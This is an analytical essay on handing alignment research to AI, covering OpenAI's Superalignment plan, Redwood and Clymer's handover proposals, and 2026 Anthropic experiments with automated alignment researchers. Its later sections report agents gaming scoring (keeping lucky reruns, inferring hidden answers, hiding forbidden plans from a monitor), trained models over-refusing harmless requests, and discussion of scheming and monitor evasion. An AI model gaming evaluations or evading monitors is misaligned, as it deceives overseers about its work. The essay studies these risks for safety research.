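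For example, a woman might leave money to the village where she grew up. She could tell her trustees to build a school, but that would be a waste if the village has no children in fifty years. Or she could tell them to spend the money on whatever she would have chosen if she had lived to see what the village had become. The second instruction relies less on her predicting what the village will need, but it requires trustees who can work out what she would have wanted and will do it.

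Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, had tried to make the idea exact two years before the book came out. Paul Christiano did not think the result solved the control problem. But he knew of no earlier precise goal that a machine could pursue without restrictions and without obviously terrible consequences. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a simple informal version, in which the value of a possible world w is

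U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

The essay then argues that people can leave a second problem to AI. A machine designed to achieve a high U has to compare the expected results of its possible actions, and philosophers disagree about how to define that comparison.

People would still have to choose the process of reflection, including who reflects and with what information. They would also have to make the machine act on the outcome, and *Superintelligence 20*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes him on why the timing is difficult. A machine may be unable to represent any human value while it is unintelligent, but may be able to resist attempts to change its motives once it is superintelligent. Indirect normativity makes representing values easier, because the builders no longer have to spell out every one, but it does not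 address the machine's resistance.

The same discussion quotes a critic who would feel safer with a superintelligence that followed the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that worked out what is moral for itself. The worry is reasonable, because nobody could check the machine's answer. If it concluded that people would, on reflection, approve of something they now find abhorrent, they could not tell whether this was moral progress or a mistake. But refusing to defer can also preserve moral errors, as fixing the morality of 1700 in place would have preserved slavery.

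### Leaving the research to the machine

The plans of the 2020s mostly set aside the question of ultimate values and have AI do alignment research. In March 2022 Jan Leike, who led the alignment team at OpenAI, proposed building a "minimal viable product" for alignment, by which he meant an AI system aligned just well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. Leike argued that people may not be able to find a permanent solution by themselves, but they may not need to if they can build a system that helps them look for one.

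Leike and two colleagues set out the plan more fully in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022).

1. Train AI systems with human feedback, so that they follow instructions on tasks people can judge.
2. Train systems that help people to judge harder tasks, for instance by pointing out flaws in another system's work.
3. Train systems to do alignment research, while people increasingly review it rather than produce it.

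The aim was to "off-load almost all of the cognitive labor" of alignment research to AI. The AI would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas at once. It also would not have to be good at everything, and a narrower system should be easier to align.

The plan depends on the claim that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it. Ashby had noted that briefing a deputy takes the same capacity as doing the job. Leike in effect replies that judging the deputy's work takes less. Checking a sudoku solution or a proof in Lean is easier than producing one. OpenAI's evidence was that model-written critiques helped people find 50 per cent more flaws in summaries. That is a large improvement, but a reader can check a summary against the original text. Someone reviewing a new argument that a future system will be safe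 has nothing comparable to check it against.

OpenAI also listed some ways the plan could fail. AI assistance might amplify small biases in the assistant. More seriously, the least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use before alignment was solved. Leike had warned in March that a system good at alignment research would probably be good at AI research in general, and might speed up the development of dangerous AI more than it sped up alignment research. He thought this mattered less if AI research was going to be automated anyway.

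### OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023–2024

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) gave the plan a budget and a four-year deadline. It announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence in that time. The team aimed first to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence in stages. AXRP's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the plan as building a trustworthy human-level researcher and then using it to solve the rest of the problem.

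OpenAI's promise was careful by the standards of earlier programmes. OpenAI specified the problem, the solver and the date. The team planned to test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods caught them. OpenAI also defined success as evidence and arguments that convinced machine learning and safety researchers.

OpenAI pledged its alignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years. Six anonymous people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI never delivered this (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). They said that managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more computing power, although it had received nowhere near 20 per cent. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune, but Leike said publicly when he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

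One of Kahn's sources also said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. The table shows what each of three interpretations mentioned by this source would imply for the ten months the team existed.

| Reading of the pledge | Share of the July 2023 computing power due by May 2024 |
|---|---|
| 20 per cent in each of four years | about 17 per cent |
| 5 per cent a year | about 4 per cent |
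| 1 or 2 per cent a year at first, and most of it in the fourth year | about 1 or 2 per cent |

Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing and not yet have broken its promise. A promise of resources for a deferred problem needs a schedule as well as a total, so that the people working on the problem can tell when the company has fallen behind.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its members to other work. The team had published one notable result, a December 2023 experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Most of Kahn's sources thought the team had more trouble getting computing power after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. One said the team had had trouble getting it from the start. After the resignations, Altman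 and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that relied more on testing models under development.

The four years end in July 2027, so the promise is not yet overdue, but the team that was to keep it has been gone for more than two years and did not last long enough to show whether the method works. The episode does show a practical weakness in this kind of plan. In the astronomers' model of waiting, the researcher's budget is still there when the faster computer arrives, but OpenAI's alignment team had to compete for computing power with the people building and selling the general solver, and lost. Leike went to Anthropic, whose researchers have since run experiments with automated alignment researchers.

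### Leaving judgement and strategy to the machine

Under OpenAI's plan, people would still judge the quality of the research. In February 2025, Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, asked when they could stop doing this too. He called this "passing the buck", meaning that AI agents do most of a company's research on AI software and human oversight no longer makes much difference to safety.

A company might hand its safety research over to AI without deciding to. Clymer imagines a researcher whose AI agents complete 10,000 tasks a day, each of which would take a person four hours. Reviewing one day's output would take 167 hours, even at one minute per task. The researcher could still approve the work, but would not notice if the agents were inventing safety results.

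Clymer compared three ways of handing over with a chief executive's options for staffing a project.

- **Hand over the whole job.** The executive hires a project manager, and the developer gives one AI system the task of creating safe superintelligence.
- **Hand over the next step.** The executive hires a recruiter to find the manager, and the developer has the system build a more capable successor, which takes over in turn.
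- **Ask for advice first.** The executive asks a credible friend who would like the job, and the developer asks the system whether to trust it with either of the other tasks.

Handing alignment research to AI agents would be safer than keeping people in charge if the agents were more trustworthy than the people they replaced and more capable at everything the task requires. Developers could test capability by leaving the safety research of 2024 out of a system's training data and seeing whether the system can rediscover the results. Trustworthiness is harder to establish, because a system that was faking good behaviour would pass the same tests as a trustworthy one.

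Clymer compared two options and did not claim that either is safe in absolute terms. That is a fair way to choose between them, since human overseers also make mistakes and leak secrets, but it leaves out a third option, which is to not build the more capable system yet.

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, goes further. It considers what it would take for AI systems to do almost all the work of building their successors, manage risks from other AI projects and hostile states, and make the strategic decisions, including when to make AI more capable and when to hold back. People would still decide long-run questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth, and the AI systems would remain open to correction. Bostrom's proposal reverses this division, with the machine working out the values.

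Redwood advises handing over to systems only slightly more capable than the minimum needed. Less capable systems are less likely to scheme, meaning to strategically pursue a hidden objective. They are also easier to oversee and less able to seize power if something goes wrong.

One objection is that smarter systems would finish sooner. Redwood replies that people will need at least a few months to prepare a safe handover, so the speed of the AI system afterwards hardly matters. Suppose the preparation takes three months and the remaining work would take people two and a half years. A system 20 times as fast as people would finish that work in six weeks, and one 500 times as fast would finish it in two days, so the whole process would take four and a half months or just over three. But if the remaining work would take people 20 years, the slower system would need a year and the faster one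 two weeks. So the reply holds only if the remaining work is fairly small, and nobody knows how large it is. Redwood also replies that the slower system could itself decide to hand over to a faster one, after more study than people could manage in the time.

| Plan | Research labour | Judgement of results | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike and OpenAI, 2022 | AI does almost all of it | People, with help from AI | People |
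| Superalignment, 2023 | AI | People, with help from AI and automated tests | People |
| Clymer, 2025 | AI | AI, after the handover | Depends on the task handed over |
| Redwood Research | AI | AI | AI, except for long-run questions of value |

OpenAI's two plans rely mainly on people being able to check the AI's answers. Clymer and Redwood expect that people will eventually be unable to do this, so their plans rely on trusting the AI. Clymer's plan is the clearest example of the strong form of the argument for waiting, because he advised most human researchers to work on the handover rather than on aligning superintelligence. By contrast, OpenAI kept other teams working on the safety of its current models, and Redwood would prefer much more time for human work first.

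### The chain of handovers

All of these plans can work in stages, with each AI system helping to make the next one safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes such a chain to study how it could fail.

1. People build Agent 0 and satisfy themselves that it is not scheming.
2. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on ways to align Agent 1, which will be somewhat more capable.
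3. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming, given the evidence.
4. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which joins the research on Agent 2.
5. The cycle repeats, and people hand over a larger share of the work each time.

At first the agents write code and run experiments, while people choose the questions and assemble the safety assessment. Later the agents propose their own measures of alignment and assemble much of the assessment, and people act more like a research funder. The assessment of Agent 1 also has to cover whether anyone will be able to judge its research well enough to assess Agent 2, since an agent with no hidden objective may still be a poor researcher.

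The chain needs an Agent 0 that is not scheming, because a scheming one could sabotage everything after it. It also needs small gaps in capability between agents, so that each can align the next. If the researchers know they have not found a way to align the next agent, they can stop. It is worse if they wrongly believe they have found one, which Bowkis and colleagues argue could happen even when no agent is scheming.

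Suppose a chain has ten handovers and each is sound with probability 0.98. If the handovers are independent, the probability that all ten are sound is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. A 1 in 50 risk of failure might seem tolerable for a single step, but the risk for the whole chain is almost 1 in 5.

| Probability that each handover is sound | All of 10 sound | All of 20 sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
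| 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Smaller steps may make each handover safer, but they also require more handovers. Ten handovers with a 0.98 chance of success each have about a 0.82 chance of all succeeding, and so do twenty with a 0.99 chance each. Halving the gap between agents therefore improves the odds only if it more than halves the risk of each handover.

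The handovers may not be independent. If no two failures ever coincide, the risks add up and the chain succeeds with probability 0.80. If one shared cause, such as a flawed test used at every stage, causes all the failures, it succeeds with probability 0.98. Independence is close to the worst case if each step really has a 0.98 chance of success. An error in that figure matters much more. If the assessed figure is 0.98 but the true one is 0.90, the chain has about a one in three chance of success.

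The calculation also treats every fault as permanent. Clymer hopes that alignment is like a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a small push. Redwood hopes for a similar "Basin of Good Deference", in which systems that start out sufficiently aligned, wise and competent make their successors more so. If later agents found and repaired half of the faults, the risk of lasting failure would be about 1 per cent a handover, and the chain would succeed with probability 0.90. But an agent will repair only the faults that it can recognise and wants to remove, and a scheming agent would want to keep its own. Redwood is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but not that it is easy to reach.

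### Why supporters would go ahead

Supporters know that the chain could break, but they want to try it partly because human researchers are too few and too slow. Leike wrote in 2022 that his field had more promising projects than people to carry them out, and that automation would let an organisation turn computing power into alignment research. Clymer roughly calculates that if agents work ten times as fast as people, six months of their research equals five years of human work. This assumes that research time is mostly spent thinking. Faster thinking helps much less when researchers have to wait for a large training run to finish.

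Proponents also argue that each step is much easier than the whole problem. Leike said in 2023 that nobody knew how to align a system vastly smarter than people, but that researchers only needed to align the next generation. This is the strongest part of the case, because a developer can study a slightly more capable system by extending tests that already work. The argument is weaker once people can no longer judge the results themselves, because the evidence that a step was small then comes from the AI agents.

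The last reason is competition. Redwood expects developers who refuse to rely on AI for more and more decisions to fall behind those who do. It concludes that a hurried handover would carry huge risks but is probably the best strategy available if nobody can buy more time. Even if this is right, it is a reason to prepare for a handover, not to expect one to succeed. The argument is also partly circular, because each developer is hurrying to match rivals who are hurrying to match it. Redwood gives the systems a more than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks after a good start, given a lead of about a month over other dangers, but marks the figure with a question mark.

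## Experiments with automated alignment researchers in 2026

Jan Leike and colleagues at Anthropic tried part of his earlier plan in 2026. They gave AI agents an alignment problem and a way to score answers, and let them propose methods and run the experiments. People still chose the problem and the test, so this was an early stage of automated alignment research.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

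In April, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported an experiment on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, a problem OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied in 2023. The weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and the strong model learns from the labels. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. In the main task, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Both models were small, though the strong one was about eight times the size of the weak one.

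A student that copies every label also learns the teacher's mistakes. Wen and colleagues measured how far the student got beyond its teacher with a score called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy).

The best accuracy is what the same student reaches when it learns from correct labels. Suppose the teacher picks the better reply 60 per cent of the time, and a student trained on correct labels does so 80 per cent of the time. A student that learns from the teacher's labels and reaches 65 per cent has recovered 5 points of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.25. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

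Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days. With the accuracies in the example, these scores correspond to 64.6 and 79.4 per cent. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

Each agent had its own workspace and could read the others' findings on a shared forum. The researchers gave each one a deliberately vague starting direction, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still got almost triple the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study. Making the agents follow a fixed sequence of steps worsened the results. Agents that could choose their own steps tested an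 idea on a small scale before spending hours on it.

One of their methods assumes that the teacher is more reliable on some questions than on others. Suppose the teacher labels reply A as better, but the strong model, before any training, gives A only a 20 per cent chance of being better. If the teacher is right 90 per cent of the time on comparisons like this one, combining its label with the strong model's estimate gives A a 69 per cent chance. If the teacher is right only 60 per cent of the time, A's chance is 27 per cent, and the student learns mostly from the opposite label. The method estimates the teacher's reliability from the data, trains the student, then repeats the estimate using the student's improved predictions. Its PGR was 0.78.

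The comparison with people favours the agents in several ways. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could build on the researchers' versions or invent new methods. The agents also worked for many more hours than two people can in a week. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, turned the test set into "a validation set", meaning data used to choose among methods rather than to measure their final performance. The top score therefore includes some luck. But a laboratory can buy another 800 hours of this work for $18,000 and have the results within a week, and it can't hire experienced researchers that quickly.

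### Transfer to other tasks

Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, in which the models had to judge whether mathematics answers and computer programs were correct. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still about twice as good as the best method people had tuned. The other method reached 0.75 in mathematics but left the student worse than its teacher in coding. This method relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much worse for code.

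The researchers also tried the reliability method on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production systems. The model improved by half a point, which is within the noise. Its own judgments of the replies were too weak to correct the labels, perhaps because the researchers had only asked it to choose between the letters A and B. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* said the results "vanished in production". This was the only trial on a large model, the kind the research is meant to help supervise, but one trial of one method can't show that the agents' methods never work on large models.

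Transfer matters more here than in most machine-learning research because calculating PGR requires an answer key. Wen and colleagues had the correct labels and hid them from the agents. When people really are the weak teacher, nobody has the correct labels, so nobody can calculate the best accuracy or how much of the gap a method has recovered. They would have to choose a method that worked on tasks with an answer key and hope that it carried over. Anthropic suggests that a method that generalised well enough could train agents to judge vaguer kinds of research, such as how to plan a project. This would be very useful, but a method that works in mathematics and fails in coding does not yet generalise well enough.

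### How agents exploited the scoring

Some agents raised their scores without getting the student to learn anything from its teacher. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and had the student choose that. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others repeated training with the same method many times and kept the luckiest result, or worked out hidden answers from small changes in the score. Lenat had the same problem with the EURISKO rule that credited itself with other rules' discoveries.

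Anthropic detected these entries and disqualified them. But none of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

Some of the shortcuts in mathematics and coding also worked on test questions that were harder or came from a different source. Researchers often use such questions to catch methods that have only learned the quirks of their training data, but these shortcuts would have passed, so someone had to examine what the methods did. This was still practical. Wen and colleagues report that they spent far less time understanding the agents' solutions than they would have spent devising them. This supports Leike's claim that evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it, at least for small experiments with a clear aim. Wen and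 colleagues expect later agents to produce ideas that are harder to verify.

### Ten known alignment failures

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), dealt with misbehaviour in the models themselves. It covered ten kinds of failure that researchers could already measure with public benchmarks, including these four:

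| Failure | What the model does | Test that the agents never saw |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Users who keep pushing back, on new questions |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document | Tasks in which the model uses tools |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage | A different set of games |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false | New reasons to deceive |

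The other failures included inventing facts, revealing private information, and helping with disguised harmful requests. The work followed the same steps for each failure.

1. Four AI agents surveyed earlier research.
2. Five more agents, copies of Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods. They described each one in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. An AI monitor read the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied the answers of a stronger model.
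4. An approved method trained a small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks.
5. The agents read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The agents submitted a trained model and never saw the test questions, which ruled out several of the tricks from April. The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one that the trained model closed. Chen and colleagues combined these scores using a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking the root. A method that closed 60 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score 0, compared with 40 under an ordinary average.

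For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further tests worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The best method for deception closed 82 per cent of the distance, but the best for sycophancy closed only 26 per cent.

The deception method deals with a model that can correctly name the capital of Australia but will still go along with a document that gives it as Sydney. Training only on false statements might teach the model to contradict everything, so the agent paired each false statement with a true one in the same wording. The model had to correct Sydney and accept Canberra, and it could distinguish the two cases only by whether the statement was true.

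Chen and colleagues also had an AI auditor make up new situations and talk to the trained models, while an AI judge rated the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The average rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection, but only from 7.5 to 5.7 for deception, a little over a quarter of the way to the safest rating. Someone who had seen only the deception benchmarks would have expected a better result, though benchmark scores and the judge's ratings aren't directly comparable.

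The models also became worse at following precise instructions. Test scores fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods still passed the study's check on general ability because the samples were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

### Agents compared with 28 researchers

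To compare the agents with people, the study recruited 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each had published on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get that far.

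The people wrote down their methods but could not test them, and the study's staff implemented and scored each one. The agents saw the result of each attempt before making the next, so Chen and colleagues decline to treat this as a direct comparison. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on ability, a problem a researcher might well fix after seeing the first result. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method shared a core approach, which was to train the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a neutral question. The agents may have done better mainly because they had about 150 attempts, not because they had better ideas.

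Choosing the best of 150 results also makes that result look better than it is. If 150 methods are equally good and each measurement has a typical error of 3 points, the highest score will be about 8 points too high on average, by chance. Chen and colleagues point out this bias. It can't explain the audit results, because the team did not use the audits to choose the methods.

The agents scored about the same in thirty runs that started from a human idea as in thirty that didn't. All the agents had read a survey of published research, nearly all of it presumably by people, which weakens this result as evidence against human guidance. In April, different starting directions had helped considerably. In August, Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas for resisting disguised requests, but the agents soon converged on one kind of method.

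The agents were clearly cheaper than the human researchers. The study's researchers earned $150 an hour, so one idea could cost up to $1,200. Model fees were about $4 an hour per agent, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, plus the computing power for training. Agents are a cheap way to search for a method if people choose the benchmark and check the winning method.

Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent) because the agents had cheated. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. In others, an agent disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer or made training data that imitated a benchmark. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and none was a method that the study reported. The count includes only cheating that an AI monitor caught and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed,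 so some may have been missed.

Catching it could also become harder. The monitor read the agents' written reasoning, in which some of them openly discussed what they were doing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

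### Many failures at once, and a stronger model

Fixing one failure can make another worse, so Chen and colleagues also had agents work on ten failures at once. Twelve agents spent a week on a model with 32 billion parameters. The best acceptable method scored about 22 on a scale of 0 to 100. The highest-scoring method got 48, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model had started to refuse harmless requests. Of the 73 methods they rejected, 69 had this fault.

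The researchers had expected excessive refusals, since refusing more is the easiest way for a model to look safe, and had set up a check for them. If they had not thought of this, the agents would have delivered a less useful model with a much better score. Ashby's selector would also miss any problem that its designers had not thought to check for.

The experiment closest to the chain of handovers used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable (158 against 156 on an index of general capability). The early version had received some initial training with alignment data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65 per cent on a combined audit of the ten failures. The version Anthropic released, after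 its full alignment training, scores 72 per cent.

This is encouraging for a step from one generation to the next. But Sonnet 5 was working to improve its results on that very audit, while Anthropic's full training had to serve many other purposes, so the two percentages don't show that 2,400 examples can replace most of that training. The gap in capability was also small, and people had already decided which failures to look for.

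These studies are good evidence that agents can do useful research on checkable alignment problems. They don't cover failures that nobody has a test for, including rare ones and those too minor in today's models for anyone to have built a benchmark. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements last when a model later goes through long training on other tasks, as commercial models usually do. They caution that benchmarks and audits are only proxies for a model's behavior in real use, and that their results may not extend to tasks where people can't reliably judge the answer.

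### How far alignment training generalises

A developer can test a model in only a small fraction of the situations it will meet, so the value of a repair depends on how well it works in the rest. Chen and colleagues found that how well a repair generalises depends partly on how many tests the agents are trying to pass. When a team worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, its best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark, but 2 per cent on a second and minus 12 per cent on a third, where the model got worse. Three teams each worked on one benchmark for disguised harmful requests, and their methods produced almost no average gain on the benchmarks they hadn't seen.

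Anthropic's experiments with its own models suggest that the content of the training examples also matters. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing the choice. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well. A model trained directly on cases like those in the test did better on the test but no better on separate audits.

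Seven months later, Lindsey, who studies what happens inside models (interpretability) at the same company, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also found that only some training carried over, so the two accounts are compatible. Lindsey's account is more recent and describes the company's wider experience, so it is probably the better guide to what happens by default.

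The practical difficulty for automated research is that people can't yet predict which training will generalise. Chen and colleagues found this hard to predict even for benchmarks, and they recommend having agents work on as many benchmarks as possible. More benchmarks help against failures that resemble known ones, but for other failures someone has to think of and run a new test.

### The share of AI research that AI does

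The agents in these studies worked on problems that people had prepared. Anthropic has also tried to estimate how much of its ordinary research and development AI does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes a public measure of this. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records and had Claude grade AI's part in them on a six-level scale.

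By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of it from general instructions while people supervise. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, but it did none of the measured work entirely by itself. The rise is large even if the grading is rough. Claude graded its own contribution, so outside checks would be valuable, and Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its data.

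How much AI speeds up research depends on more than the 26 per cent of the work it leads. If AI did that share instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be about a third faster. In practice, AI also speeds up some of the rest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, though not yet twice as fast.

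Estimates differ on how much more productive staff would have to be to double the speed. Anthropic once estimated that this would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research takes this to mean that staff would have to work about 40 times as fast, and guesses that about five times as fast would be enough. The answer depends on how much of the work is waiting for experiments.

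In October, Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account of its own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was taking over some parts of it. But on 29 November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in its recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI's contribution may have grown in those weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant help with particular tasks. The October finding deserves more weight because it came from a formal assessment, whereas Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview.

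There is less evidence about whether AI can decide what to work on. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude scored 51 per cent in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That is a quick improvement in a kind of judgement the benchmark studies hardly required. But choosing the next step in a project is easier than deciding which project would make a future system safe.

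AI does most of the checking of this work, too. One of Anthropic's monitors examines agents' actions before they take effect, and in August it blocked about 1 in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. That may be a sensible use of their time if the monitors rank the cases well, but people mostly see cases that an AI system has selected.

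None of these estimates shows whether alignment research is speeding up as much as other AI research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data, mainly from capability tests, may not show whether automation helps capabilities research more than safety research. Anthropic now publishes how it divides its computing power between the two, but notes that safety research usually needs less, so safety's share of computing power is a poor measure of the effort devoted to it.

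Chen and colleagues say safety could fall behind because some failures may take longer to test for. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train and the benchmarks never changed. But some of the more serious failures may appear only when an agent works on a task for days, and researchers may need many runs to see them reliably. An agent can make 15 attempts in a month if each test takes two days, and more than 700 if each takes an hour.

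## Whether alignment can be deferred: the arguments of 2025 and 2026

Some people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work, think alignment is the only problem to solve before it arrives. They reason that a misaligned superintelligence would take over, so the other problems would stop mattering, while an aligned one could solve them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) examine which problems people could leave to an aligned superintelligence. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years, which would raise many hard problems and leave little time for each.

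### Problems that can wait, and problems that can't

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems should wait. If AI will soon be much better at finding new drugs, searching for them by hand today helps only until the AI arrives. Suppose a team finds two promising drugs a year, and in three years an AI starts finding 200 a year. After the AI's first year, the team's six drugs make up less than 3 per cent of the total.

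This reasoning holds only if later work would replace earlier work, so that a team that waits loses only what it would have achieved in the meantime. The reasoning is weaker for a drug that is ready for trials, because AI can't shorten years of testing in the same way. Problems that will probably arise late are better candidates for waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse put nanotechnology in this group, though they would still like a few people to become experts in it now.

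Other problems will arrive before the solver does. Someone could use only moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. If that person then controlled the superintelligence, nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. People can sometimes postpone a problem like this. For example, governments could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System until everyone has had time to consider, with AI's help, who should own what is out there.

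Some opportunities also close early. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons and may reach major agreements on outer space around 2027. The main space treaty has lasted almost 60 years with little change, so new rules could still be in force when superintelligence arrives.

People and institutions are slow, too. A treaty can take years to negotiate, and an official who knows nothing about AI can't learn enough in a week. If events had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier. This argument for starting early assumes that AI won't speed up negotiation as much as it speeds up technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves hope that AI diplomats will broker agreements people could not reach alone. If such tools began to settle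 real disputes in days, governments would have less reason to start negotiating treaties years ahead.

Rivals can make some bargains only while they don't know who will win. The United States and China could agree now that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse think both could accept such a deal, because a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20 per cent chance of all of it.

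For example, suppose the deal would give the loser 20 per cent, and each country values a share at its square root, so that 20 per cent is worth 0.45 and 80 per cent is worth 0.89. A country with an even chance of winning expects 0.50 without the deal and 0.67 with it. But a country with a 90 per cent chance expects 0.90 without the deal and 0.85 with it, so it would refuse. On these assumptions, the leader would refuse once its chance of winning passed about 81 per cent. Signing early also achieves little unless the two sides can find a way to hold the winner to the deal.

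Early work can also make the solver useful sooner. People can collect the data that a specialised system would need, and change the rules that keep officials from using the best models. MacAskill and Moorhouse think getting AI's help even a few months sooner could be enormously useful. Much of this residual work can start today, regardless of when superintelligence arrives.

### When alignment is the deferred problem

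MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what people can leave to a superintelligence that is already aligned. Someone who wants to defer alignment itself has to rely on a weaker system and align that system by other means. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's own test, the problem of alignment arises early.

The consequences of failure also differ. If a drug-discovery AI finds nothing, patients are no worse off, and if it suggests a harmful drug, trials will usually reveal this. If AI agents produce a faulty alignment method, people may find out only after they have used it on a system too powerful to stop.

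*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* objects that developers are leaving a problem of unknown difficulty to a method nobody has ever used, and calls their confidence "remarkable hubris". That criticism is fair when a developer builds more capable systems because it expects the method to work, but less so when a developer tries the method and is prepared to stop. The objection would be much less convincing if a weaker AI aligned a clearly more capable one and people could independently confirm the result. Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind in 2026, but the two models were almost equally capable.

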